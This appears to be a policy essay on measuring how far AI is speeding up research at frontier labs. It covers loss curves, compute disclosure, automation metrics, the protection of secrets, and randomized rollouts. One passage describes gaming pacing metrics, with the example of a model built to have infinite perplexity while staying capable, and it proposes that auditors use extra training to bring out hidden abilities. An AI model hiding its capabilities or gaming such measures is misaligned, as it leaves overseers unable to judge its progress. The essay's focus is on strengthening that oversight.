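Indexing both curves to 100 wouldn't make them comparable. Some text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows how high it is. If a model's loss falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the lab has removed two thirds of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only one third if it is 0.3. Indexed compute is easier to interpret, because a tripling means the same thing at two labs that use the same definitions. However, the index hides which lab has more compute.

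A single lab can keep the test text, the tokens and the floor fixed, so a change of slope is informative, but the lab still has to correct for changes in method. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not adjust for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new method produced 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.80 to 0.89, a difference equal to four years of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026.

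Loss curves also don't show why the pace changed. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's break may reflect two years of ordinary research reaching a finished model all at once, together with compute the company hadn't yet used for larger runs. Quarterly figures for the compute used in experiments and in final training runs would help test this.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, includes a comment on METR's assessment that raises a similar doubt about Anthropic. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The two labs may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Disclosures of final-run compute therefore need a separate line for reinforcement learning.

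### Proposals for tracking automation

In 2025, METR urged the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research. The academic paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that labs report compute's share of research spending, and it recommends tracking how researchers divide their time. Anthropic has proposed three measures, including how compute is allocated. OpenAI has called for mandatory tracking of progress toward self-improving AI.

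Anthropic's safety policy sets a more specific test. According to Cotra, the company will treat progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when automation, rather than compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that the company already has.

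Other measures are closer to the research work. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, cites a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. An unreleased model scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, although it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index. A general index could therefore miss a model's value for research. Staff surveys are easy to run, but METR asked Anthropic for finer answer options and found that the company had counted one missing response as a "no".

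Most of these proposals measure how much of the work AI does or could do, but only a measure of research output shows whether the lab is moving faster as a result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that includes a speed limit on self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Regulators would need an agreed measure of speed to enforce that limit.

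### Releasing figures while protecting secrets

The strongest objection to disclosure is that rivals would learn from the figures. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss curve gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Quarterly compute totals reveal less than the loss curve, since they contain no model designs or data center locations. Research output is more sensitive because rivals could learn from it how much improvement is still available to them.

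Rounding adds little error to an analyst's estimate. If a lab rounds its experimental compute to the nearest 10%, the standard deviation of the rounding error is about 3%, or under 2% after applying a weight of 0.6. Reporting only which doubling the figure falls in, such as 100 to 200 or 200 to 400, raises the weighted error to about 12%, which is enough to move a good series most of the way from the table's first row to its second.

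Delaying publication protects secrets better, but the data then arrives too late to serve as a warning. With data as precise as the public index, an analyst needs five quarters to detect a doubling in a lab's pace of progress. A one-year delay raises that to nine quarters, in which the lab would make as much progress as it used to make in four and a half years.

A lab may also game its figures. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and try extra training to bring out hidden abilities. They also think a third party could easily build a shared test set. For compute, an auditor could compare the reported chip-hours with cloud bills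 and check that the lab hadn't recorded chips running its agents as chips serving customers.

Disclosure would take little work for companies of this size. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Securities law is also a manageable problem. US rules generally stop a listed company from giving important unpublished information only to selected investors, but they allow it to publish figures to everyone at once or share them under a confidentiality agreement. Lawyers may still worry about liability for numbers that the lab later revises, which is another reason to mark them provisional.

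If a lab won't publish the figures, a trusted body could analyze them privately. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* describes options including sharing data with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR also recognized that disclosure might discourage labs from looking for risks. A fixed list of required figures would reduce that danger, because labs would have to measure them even if the results might look bad.

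When Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, METR could disclose whether its findings depended on those parts, but readers still can't check the reasoning. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that safety standards can't develop if they rest on opaque judgment. The analysts could ease this problem by publishing their method and code before they see the data, then releasing the estimates with their margins of error.

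Labs should also publish numbers instead of only saying whether a threshold was met. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic would have told readers more by calling its speed-up roughly two than by stating publicly that it was below two.

### Separating AI from everything that grew with it

Even complete figures might not be enough to isolate AI's contribution, because compute, staff and internal model use have all grown together. If compute and staff predict 95% of the variation in AI use, the standard error of AI's estimated effect is about 4.5 times (√(1 ÷ 0.05)) what it would be if AI use were unrelated to them. A study would need 20 times as many observations to make up for that. Progress can also speed up because research becomes easier. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that some recent acceleration came from new opportunities, such as reinforcement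 learning, and not from more research effort.

An analyst therefore needs periods when AI use changed and the other inputs didn't. Outages and sudden security restrictions can create such periods, as long as they don't also interrupt experiments. Labs could produce better evidence by randomly choosing which teams get a new model a few weeks before others.

Suppose a lab randomly gives 500 of its 1,000 researchers a new agent one quarter before the rest, and individual output has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. The lab would have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% difference between the groups. Trends in its total output could not reveal an effect that small within decades. The experiment would need a fair measure of each person's output, and the difference between the groups would be harder to measure if researchers helped one another. It would also measure only the agent's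 effect on individuals. If everyone then got the agent and had to compete for the same chips, the lab as a whole could gain less than the experiment suggested.
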